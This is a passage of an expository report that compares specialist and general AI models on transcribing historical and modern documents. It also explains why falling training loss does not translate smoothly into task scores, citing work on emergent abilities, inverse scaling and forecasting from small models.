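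Other evidence supports the gains among small models. *InternVL3.5* (2025), the report on another open model family, gives scores of 89.4 at 2 billion parameters and 92.4 at 4 billion on DocVQA, a test of questions about document images. The previous generation's 2-billion-parameter model scored 88.3, so doubling the size helped more than a new generation did. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), scores also rise with size among the smaller Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 models.

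*CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison for historical handwriting. It tested the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on historical pages in 29 groups of related languages. The score is one minus the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text, so 100% is perfect. On handwriting, the larger model scored 54.5% and the smaller one 42.9%, and the larger model scored higher in 20 of 21 languages. On print, the larger model scored slightly lower, 66.3% against 67.8%. It was much better at printed Bangla and Japanese but much worse at printed Finnish and Swedish.

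Within model families, Semnani and colleagues saw no clear relation between size and performance on printed pages. OpenAI's models did not rank by size on handwriting either, if their names reflect their sizes. GPT-5 Mini scored 47.5%, GPT-5 30.4% and GPT-5 Nano 14.2%.

### Small specialists against large general models

Semnani and colleagues then trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL further on 97,151 historical pages and called the result CHURRO. The pages came from 155 existing collections and covered 46 language groups and 22 centuries. CHURRO scored 82.3% on print and 70.1% on handwriting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model at the time, scored 80.9% and 63.6% and cost about 15 times as much to run.

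In the same study, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 42.9% on handwriting. A model 24 times as large scored 11.6 points higher, whereas training the smaller model on more relevant data raised its score by 27.2 points. The resulting model, CHURRO, had an advantage over Gemini because its test pages came from the same pool of collections as its training pages. It could learn their layouts and transcription conventions, which Gemini had to infer from a prompt.

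Specialist systems also lead on modern documents. *WeVisDoc* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares dozens of systems on version 1.6 of OmniDocBench, which has 1,651 pages. The benchmark's overall score averages text, formula and table accuracy. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, which has only 0.9 billion parameters, came first with 96.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9, and Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, scored 89.8. OpenDoc has 0.1 billion parameters and scored 90.7, higher than Qwen3-VL.

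The larger general models did not always score higher either. Ovis2.6, with 30 billion parameters, scored 93.7, while Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, scored 84.5. Specializing does not guarantee a high score, since DeepSeek-OCR and olmOCR-2 both finished below Gemini 3 Pro and the large Qwen model. However, accuracy was not DeepSeek-OCR's only aim, as it was also an experiment in how far the visual information from a page can be compressed.

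The next table compares these scores with those from PureDocBench. Li and colleagues did not test Gemini 3 Pro, so the last figure is for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Type | Parameters | OmniDocBench v1.6 | PureDocBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | specialist | 0.9 billion | 96.3 | 59.3 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | specialist | 1.2 billion | 95.8 | 70.1 |
| WeVisDoc-2B | specialist | 2 billion | 95.1 | 73.7 |
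| WeVisDoc-4B | specialist | 4 billion | 95.4 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | specialist | 3 billion | 86.3 | 47.0 |
| olmOCR-2 | specialist | 7 billion | 85.5 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro | general | undisclosed | 92.9 | 70.4 |

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 ranks first on OmniDocBench but scores well below Gemini on PureDocBench. Yu and colleagues measured a higher PureDocBench score for it, 67.0, using their own evaluation setup, but that is still lower than Gemini's. A likely reason for the drop between tests is that developers have had longer to tune their systems to the kinds of pages in OmniDocBench. Errors in OmniDocBench's answer key may also affect small differences in scores. Yu and colleagues cite an audit of the test's previous version, 1.5, that confirmed errors in 2,580 of 21,353 scored blocks, or 12%.

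The specialists therefore have a narrow lead. On average, general models lost 9.3 points between PureDocBench's clean and real pages. Specialists that read a page in one pass lost 13.0, and those that work in several stages lost 14.2.

### Why data and resolution can replace parameters

A transcription model has to store far less information than a general model, which has to use its parameters for subjects as varied as chemistry and computer code. It needs the shapes of letters, enough of the language to settle doubtful readings, and the usual order of text on a page. A few billion parameters can hold much of that if the training data cover it well.

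Additional training can make up for a smaller size, as the WeVisDoc models illustrate. Yu and colleagues trained the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on about 40 million document records, then on a second set of about 5 million that focused on the models' remaining weaknesses. Before this training, the 4-billion model led the 2-billion one by 5.4 points on PureDocBench (67.5 against 62.1). Afterwards it led by only 1.7 (75.5 against 73.9). The training added 11.8 points to the smaller model, more than twice the gain from doubling its size. On OmniDocBench, the 2-billion model trained on both sets also beat the 4-billion model trained on only the first.

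Extra training also fixes some errors that have little to do with recognizing letters. Semnani and colleagues examined 50 transcriptions from the original 3-billion Qwen model and found serious reading-order errors in 42% and major invented passages in 36%. When the model could not read an eighteenth-century Dutch letter, it wrote the Dutch for "This is a letter". After training, reading-order errors fell to 16% and the invented passages disappeared. A larger model might also make fewer such mistakes, but training on correctly transcribed pages is a cheaper way to teach a model to read columns in the right order.

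Resolution matters because shrinking an image can erase the details that distinguish letters. A page of 50 lines in an image 2,500 pixels high has about 50 pixels per line. If software shrinks the image to 750 pixels, each line has about 15, and a dot that was four pixels wide is now about one. In Arabic script, that dot may be all that separates two letters. Extra parameters can help a model guess the missing letter from context, but they cannot restore the detail. Semnani and colleagues chose their base model partly because it accepts large images of varying shape, and they allowed images of up to 2,500 by 2,500 pixels.

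Some specialist models, including MinerU2.5 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, first find the regions of a page and then read each one at high resolution. Splitting a page can lower the score, because it removes context and makes the result depend on finding the regions correctly. When Semnani and colleagues had Microsoft's Azure OCR locate the text and Gemini 2.5 Pro read each piece, the score on print was 52.6%, compared with 80.9% for Gemini alone. None of these studies varied only the resolution, so they do not show how many extra parameters would improve the score as much as a sharper image would.

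### Other languages and scripts

In the tests by Semnani and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0% on Italian handwriting, 80.0% on English, 30.4% on Hebrew and 15.8% on Sanskrit. The same model, with the same parameter count, ranged from usable to nearly useless. A forecast for a particular collection therefore needs to account for its language and script.

Earlier comparisons found a similar divide. According to the summary in *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026), general models were competitive on modern English handwriting, but specialized systems were clearly better on German, multilingual and historical documents.

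*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), a project on court records written in Latin, provides the best evidence on whether gains between model generations carry over. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not produce a single reasonable transcription. Gemini 3 Pro produced acceptable ones, with a word error rate below 30%, for three of 14 cases. It returned nothing for two and invented text in the other nine. Humphries's results also improved from one generation to the next, but a constant percentage reduction would not have predicted this change from complete failure to occasional success.

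In *ATHAAR*, El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts. Its character error rate was between 16.3% and 21.7%, roughly ten times Gemini 3 Pro's strict rate on the fur-trade documents. Flash is the cheaper model, which may explain part of the gap. The pages were legible enough that two trained annotators who transcribed the same four differed by only 2.6%. One line contained a long decorative stroke, and Gemini produced 4,037 characters for it instead of 11. That line alone would have raised the average error in one experiment from 18.9% to 74.3% if El Jamiy and colleagues had not removed such strokes before scoring.

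A blog article, *Mid-C20th Yiddish HTR*, describes a much smaller test of Gemini 3 Pro on a letter from the 1940s. The author revised the prompt several times on the first five lines and obtained character error rates between 0% and 17%. The same prompt then failed badly on the next four lines, which are the fairer test because the author had not used them to develop the prompt. The letter described a locksmith's workshop, and the model replaced one technical term with the greeting "Sholom Aleichem". Telling the model the subject of the letter helped. Gemini also calculated its own error rates. The author tried no earlier model, so the experiment cannot show a gain between generations.

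### Whether general models overtake the specialists

Supporters of scaling can argue, following Sutton's "bitter lesson", that specialist models lead only for a while. CHURRO's history partly supports this. In September 2025, CHURRO was ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. By early 2026, Boillet and colleagues were testing it against Gemini 3 Pro on 453 images in 29 languages, with 290 of the images taken from CHURRO's own dataset. They found that proprietary models gave the most consistent results. On a few German newspaper images, Gemini 3 Pro had a character error rate of 5.7%, against 9.6% for CHURRO. On ten pages of modern Chinese handwriting, Gemini's rate was 5.0% and CHURRO's was 106.9%.

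CHURRO had scored 78.2% on historical Chinese handwriting in its developers' test, so its failure on the modern pages suggests that its skill did not extend far beyond its training material. It also did badly on the Arabic manuscripts, with error rates from 59.3% to 120.3%. But El Jamiy and colleagues gave every model single lines, and CHURRO was trained on whole pages, so the difference in format probably caused some of these errors.

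But these comparisons are between newer general models and a specialist from 2025. Newer specialists have scored almost as high as the best general models. Among the models on PureDocBench released by the end of February 2026, the best general model (Qwen3.5, with 122 billion parameters) scored 74.1 and the best specialist (FD-RL, with 4 billion) scored 73.9. By the end of August, the leaders were GLM-5.3-Flash, a general model, with 79.7 and TeleOCR, a specialist, with 78.6. TeleOCR scored higher than GLM-5.3-Flash on clean pages (87.2 to 83.0) but lower on real ones (69.1 to 75.0).

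Specialized models still held the top places on OmniDocBench in September 2026, although Yu and colleagues' comparison did not include the general models released that summer. On the medieval court records, Gemini 3 Pro did not beat the project's own specialized model, even in the three cases it transcribed acceptably.

General models may never gain a lasting lead over specialists, because specialists are built from them and benefit when they improve. CHURRO began as Qwen2.5-VL and WeVisDoc as Qwen3-VL. When a better open model appears, anyone with suitable pages can train it further, and the resulting specialist may again beat general models many times its size.

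## Why a lower loss does not fix a task score

The 2022 scaling formula gives a model's loss, but historians measure its errors by counting wrong letters and words. Converting loss to an error rate requires knowing how well the model does on the few tokens that matter for the task and how the test scores them. Because of these two steps, the score can rise smoothly, jump, stay flat or even fall as loss falls smoothly.

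### An average over all text

Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and a single task depends on very few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit in the answer to a sum. If a model learns to add, its loss on those digits might fall from 2.3 (a one-in-ten guess) to 0.1. Its overall loss would fall by only 0.0022, or about a tenth of a percent of a total near 2. By comparison, doubling the parameters in the 2020 experiments cut the loss by about 5%. A model could therefore go from guessing to near-perfect arithmetic without visibly changing its loss curve. The loss can also fall a long way for reasons unrelated to arithmetic while the arithmetic score stays flat.

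Averaging also hides differences between models. A model with a penalty of 1 on every token has the same loss as one with a penalty of 0 on half the tokens and 2 on the rest. To test whether such differences matter, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks over the last 80% of its training run. The network used the model's earlier accuracies and its probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, an S-shaped curve that converts average loss into accuracy, was off by 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss.

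The network had one advantage in that comparison, because it used the run's earlier accuracies and the curve did not. A second version of the network also used those accuracies, but only an average of the token probabilities. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing what happens next in an everyday scene, its error was 1.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the full version. On MMLU's exam questions, the two versions had almost equal errors, so the detail lost by averaging matters much more for some tasks than for others.

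The text that the loss is averaged over also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models that other researchers had trained on two public datasets, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4 text, the RedPajama models seemed to do better for a given loss on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do better, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

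### All-or-nothing marking

Even the loss on the tokens of the correct answer does not determine the task score, because many tests give credit only for a fully correct answer. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p^10. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99, a gain of nine points per token, therefore raises the score from 35% to 90%, a gain of 55 points.

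In the next table, the loss on the answer's tokens halves at each step. Every token is assumed to have the same loss, so p = e^(−loss).

| Loss per answer token | Chance that a token is right | Wrong tokens per answer | Ten-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.95 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.49 | 61% |
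| 0.025 | 98% | 0.25 | 78% |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second about two. A researcher with only those two models would see a nearly flat line and have little reason to expect 61% three steps later. The number of wrong tokens, however, falls steadily across all the models.

### Clustered errors in transcription

If character errors are independent, the same calculation converts a character error rate (CER) into a word error rate (WER). Gemini 3 Pro's strict CER on Humphries's documents was 1.67%, so a five-letter word would be entirely right with probability 0.9833^5, or about 92%. That implies a WER of about 8%, but Humphries measured 4.42%.

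The errors must therefore cluster in the same words. When a model misreads a surname, it often gets several letters wrong, but the surname counts as only one wrong word. If we again assume five-letter words, each wrong word contained almost two wrong characters on average, whereas independent errors would give about one.

Character errors cluster more in some models' output than in others', so no fixed formula converts between character error rate (CER) and word error rate (WER). Claude Sonnet 3.7 did worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro on strict CER (10.45% against 8.5%) but better on strict WER (15.65% against 18.8%).

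Progress would look different again if a historian counted only pages without a single wrong word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Humphries's pages average about 200 words. If word errors were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's modified WER of 4% would give 0.03% perfect pages, and Gemini 3 Pro's 1.33% would give 7%. Two more generations, each making 60% fewer errors than the last, would give 34% and then 65%. If errors clustered, all of these figures would be higher, but a steady percentage improvement in WER would still look like a sudden ability to transcribe a page.

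### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

AI researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of abilities it called emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict them. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

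Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance on the standard test with one example, even at its largest size. GPT-3's developers suggested that their architecture might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed, so extrapolating from the earlier models' flat scores would have given the wrong prediction.

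These thresholds fall at different parameter counts in different models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, even though it used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes to the architecture may explain this. The result counts against reading (a), that the parameter count alone predicts the score.

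"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also warns that exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, can hide gradual progress. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small models even though their scores stayed flat. But the paper considers exact-match scoring an incomplete explanation for sudden jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks. Nor did the loss show how large a model had to be before its score would start to rise.

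In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that marking was the main cause of sudden jumps in task scores. Their model extends the p^10 calculation to answers of any length, though they concede in a footnote that tokens are not independent. They tested it by giving GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Scores jumped when they marked answers as exactly right or wrong, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the edits needed to correct the same answers. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest models got more problems exactly right than they would have by chance.

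They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified there appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice marking. They also deliberately produced jumps in the scores of image-processing networks by choosing a harsh measure.

These results show that a score can jump without any sudden change in the model. They help a forecaster only if someone has recorded the smoother measure. Exact answers also still matter to some users, such as a shopkeeper who needs the right total.

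Du, Zeng and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some jumps remain under smoother measures. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them repeatedly on 12 tasks during training. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. Loss therefore predicted scores better than parameter count did, at least for models with the same data, tokenizer and architecture.

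As the loss fell, scores on eight of the twelve tasks improved steadily from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models that were smaller or had less training, and these stayed close to chance on all four.

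Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval did not remove the turning point. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so that lower is better, did improve before the threshold. But a model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than that until they passed the threshold. Their early improvement was a move towards even guessing. A smooth Brier score curve therefore need not mean progress on the task, which weakens one of the 2023 arguments, in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under that score.

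*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the idea of a loss threshold on a much simpler problem, an artificial recall task. The study trained models of several sizes, and nearly all of them changed behaviour at about the same loss. The exception was the "tiny" model, which changed at a slightly higher loss on one measure.

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the data and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used, so it isn't comparable with Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94. The flat part of the curve also doesn't show where the rise will begin, so finding the threshold requires training a model past it.

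### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot tell how much of a jump in task score is due to chance. More recent work repeats the same training run many times with a different seed each time. The seed is a number that determines the model's random starting parameter values and the random order of its training data.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition, with 200 random seeds for each size. They used numbers of up to 35 digits for training and 40-digit numbers for testing. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model per size would see a sudden jump at the first success. The two groups remained when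 the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

They found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models. They randomly reset parts of each model's final layers and continued training 80 times on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. Some runs with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0% because they never learned to give an answer in the right format, while others scored 25%, which is chance, or better. These runs also split in their loss on MMLU answers, but not in their general training loss. With the same mixture, the runs with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better.

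Resetting a few layers only imitates separate training runs, and nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times. Still, models with the same size and data and almost the same training loss differed in whether they could do the task at all. Near the threshold where models start to succeed at a task, a forecast has to be a probability of success rather than a single score.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They studied Pythia, an open research family, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one test, the prompt began to repeat an earlier sequence and the model had to continue it. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped from one saved version of the model to the next. This measure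 involves no harsh marking, since it is the probability the model itself gives to a single token.

The leap came when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on, a selection made by components called attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 heads from just after the leap into the version just before it, and recovered most of the gain. Larger models made the leap earlier on average. All ten runs made it at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some smaller models never did. Because the study used tiny models and single prompts, it shows that real jumps exist, but not how common they are in large models.

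The loss curve can still be smooth, because many sudden gains at different times can add up to a gradual one. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked separate grammatical skills through training. The skills improved at different points, on both accuracy and a continuous measure, while the overall loss fell smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from late 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

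### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice tests usually take the option to which a base model gives the highest probability as its answer. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, whereas the loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability.

In this example, a question has three options, and A is correct. The table gives invented probabilities for three models of increasing size. Each model's probabilities add up to less than 1 because the model also gives some probability to other text.

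| Model | A (correct) | B | C | Loss on A | A's share of the three | Brier score | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 50% | 0.39 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 44% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Large | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.32 | 1 |

The loss on the correct answer, A, falls at every step, but the medium model gets the question wrong because it gives B a higher probability. The Brier score also worsens, so a continuous measure does not solve the problem if it includes the wrong options.

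In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely models' scores correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only about 40% of questions did. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

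Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong options don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only if one of them is close to beating the right answer. A forecaster would need to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. This may be possible because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

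A similar competition can occur in transcription, even though there is no list of options. As a model learns more surnames, it may give more probability to both "Derby" and "Darby" for the same smudged word. Whether it writes the right one depends on which gains more.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Sometimes the score falls as the loss improves, which researchers call inverse scaling. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks and found irregular patterns in 28, including inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models, meaning those with more training compute, score worse. The contest gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries.

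One winning task, Resisting Correction, closely resembles transcription. The model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. If the sentence contains "prios", the model must write "prios" and not "priors". Small models usually did this correctly, and larger ones failed more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models predict normal text more strongly, and that this overrides the instruction. The decline was even stronger for some models trained to follow instructions.

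A historian who wants "employ'd" and "Mooss" left unchanged faces the same problem. As a model gets better at predicting ordinary modern text, it assigns more probability to the modern spelling, so a lower loss could make this kind of error more likely. The large fall in Gemini's error rates shows that other improvements can outweigh this effect.

Other winning tasks contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. When asked what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options, small models answered almost at random. Larger models associated beagles with dogs but did not account for the "not", so they chose "dog" and did worse than chance. McKenzie and colleagues also attribute falling scores to imitation of human mistakes in the training data and to misleading examples in the prompt.

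Many of these trends changed direction in later models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM on the 11 tasks. The largest version of PaLM had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. The paper suggests that the largest models can ignore the easier task that misleads medium-sized ones, but it does not test this explanation.

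The largest model can still do badly on a task with a U-shaped curve. On Resisting Correction, the largest PaLM was about as bad as the smallest, or worse. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the curves for the four declining tasks U-shaped or flat. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, models of every size were almost perfect on Modus Tollens, a logic task on which scores had earlier dropped sharply with scale.

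GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens even without this help. But on Memo Trap, which asks for a famous saying with a different last word, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In a task about copying text that contains commands, models improved up to about 10^21 FLOP of training compute, then got worse as they began to obey the commands instead of copying them.

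Newer models still show some inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models do worse than smaller ones. These problems made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. A search of any large benchmark would turn up some such problems by chance, but chance is less likely to explain all of them because the same pattern appears in four model families.

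More computation at the time of use can also lower a task score. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. Humphries got the best results from Gemini 3 Pro with the lowest limit on thinking, so handwriting may be another such task.

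## Training small models to predict a larger one

On reading (b), training compute predicts a score as long as the recipe stays the same. To test this, researchers train a series of small models with one recipe, fit a curve to their scores and use it to forecast the score of a larger model. They then train the larger model and compare its score with the forecast. The forecast can fail because the larger model's score isn't used to fit the curve. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on Gemini, but several groups have run it on their own text-only base models.

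Papers report forecast errors either in percentage points or relative to the actual score. A forecast of 52% for a model that scores 50% is off by 2 percentage points, or 4% relative. Errors below are in percentage points unless labeled relative.

### From compute to loss to score

Loss follows scaling laws closely, so most forecasters work in two stages. They fit one curve to predict loss from scale and another to predict the task score from loss, then feed the first curve's prediction into the second.

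Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models on three public datasets. The models had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters and saw between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. For the second stage the researchers used this formula:

average error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit. Under this formula, each equal reduction in loss removes more errors than the last. A fit to six small models, trained with 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP in total, predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Training the larger model took about 20 times as much compute as training all six small ones.

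Average performance over 17 tasks is easier to predict than performance on any one of them, because forecasts that are too high and too low partly cancel. Gadre and colleagues acknowledge that single tasks can be hard to predict. They chose their 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 points. This filter removes noise, but it also removes tasks on which small models show no progress, which are the hardest to forecast.

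*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a "ladder" of small models to predict how two larger ones perform on individual tasks. The ladder consists of 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of data. The two target models are base models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. Its largest run used about 1/80 of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model and 1/200 of that of the 13-billion-parameter model.

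The first stage has the same form as the 2022 formula, but it predicts the loss on the correct answers to the task instead of the loss on general text. The second stage is an S-shaped curve. For PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical know-how, the fitted formulas were:

task loss = 405.66/N^0.40 + 10.16/D^0.15 + 0.72

score = 1 − 0.46 / (1 + e^(−5.03 × (task loss − 0.96)))

The smaller target has 6.9 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens (D). The first two terms come to 0.047 and 0.131, so the predicted task loss is about 0.90 and the predicted score is about 81%. The actual forecast was off by 0.8 points. The task loss is measured per byte of text rather than per token, so it isn't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94. For a model with a very high loss, the second formula gives a score of 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

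The table gives the errors on all eight tasks. Bhagia and colleagues repeated the forecasts using the loss on C4, a dataset of general web text, instead of the task loss.

| Task | Subject | Questions | Task loss, 7B model | Task loss, 13B model | C4 loss, 7B model | C4 loss, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | what happens next | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
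| PIQA | physical know-how | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | common sense | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | school science | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Errors of about 2 points or less on four tasks are impressive for an extrapolation this large, but the same method and models underpredict both ARC scores by 8 to 11 points. Switching to the C4 loss nearly eliminates the ARC errors but makes the predictions for MMLU, HellaSwag, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA worse. A forecaster would have to decide whether to use the C4 loss before knowing the larger model's scores.

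The researchers measured how much their largest ladder model's loss on each task fluctuated over its last ten saved versions. Tasks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in the step from loss to score, with a correlation of 0.82, so the fluctuations were a partial warning sign of those errors.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that includes the probabilities of the wrong options, since a multiple-choice score depends on those too. The prediction error on MMLU for the smaller target rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points, because this loss changes very little as scores improve. On PIQA, it falls only from 0.69 for guessing to 0.65 for a score of 83%, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by roughly eight points.

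All these forecasts are for a format in which the researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer. In the more familiar exam format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. The small ladder models often did no better than chance in the exam format, so the researchers could not fit a forecast to their scores. To forecast MMLU in this format, they had to use scores from the target models' own training, up to about halfway through for the smaller one and a quarter of the way for the larger. This took far more compute, and the errors were 0.3 and 0.4 points.

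Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, also had to deal with small models that score at chance. They trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters and saved each one up to 30 times during training. They fitted the curve from loss to score using every saved version that beat chance by at least five points, so a single run could supply many data points. They then forecast the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on six tests covering reading comprehension, general knowledge, reasoning, science, everyday scenes and programming. Relative errors were within 5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

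The 13-billion-parameter target used about 10 times the compute of the largest small model, compared with 5 times for the 7-billion-parameter target. It was also trained on only 97 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion model and the small models were trained on about 180. Chen and colleagues predicted loss from compute alone, which doesn't account for this difference, and that may explain some of the larger error for the 13-billion model.

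### Predicting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss altogether. The paper, from Apple, proposes this law:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

C is training compute, A and α are constants fitted separately for each test, and the score is a fraction between 0 and 1. Scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag rose faster and faster among the smaller models and flattened only among the larger ones. An ordinary power law for the score would flatten from the start, but the logarithm gives the curve this S shape and keeps it between 0 and 1.

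Suppose a model trained with 10^21 FLOP scores 40% and one trained with 10^22 scores 60%. The negative natural logarithms of these scores are 0.916 and 0.511, so ten times the compute multiplied the value by 0.558. Under the law, the next tenfold increase will do the same. The last two columns show the same calculation with a score of 57% for the second model.

| Compute (FLOP) | Score | −ln(score) | Score with 57% at 10^22 | −ln(score) |
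|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 40% | 0.916 | 40% | 0.916 |
| 10^22 | 60% | 0.511 | 57% | 0.562 |
| 10^23 (forecast) | 75% | 0.285 | 71% | 0.345 |
| 10^24 (forecast) | 85% | 0.159 | 81% | 0.212 |

Changing one score by three points moves the forecast by four, and differences of that size are common. On a test with 500 questions, such as OpenBookQA, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of questions alone. If each original score could be off by three points in either direction, the forecast for 10^23 FLOP could be anywhere from 69% to 81%. Two models are therefore too few, even if the law is exactly right.

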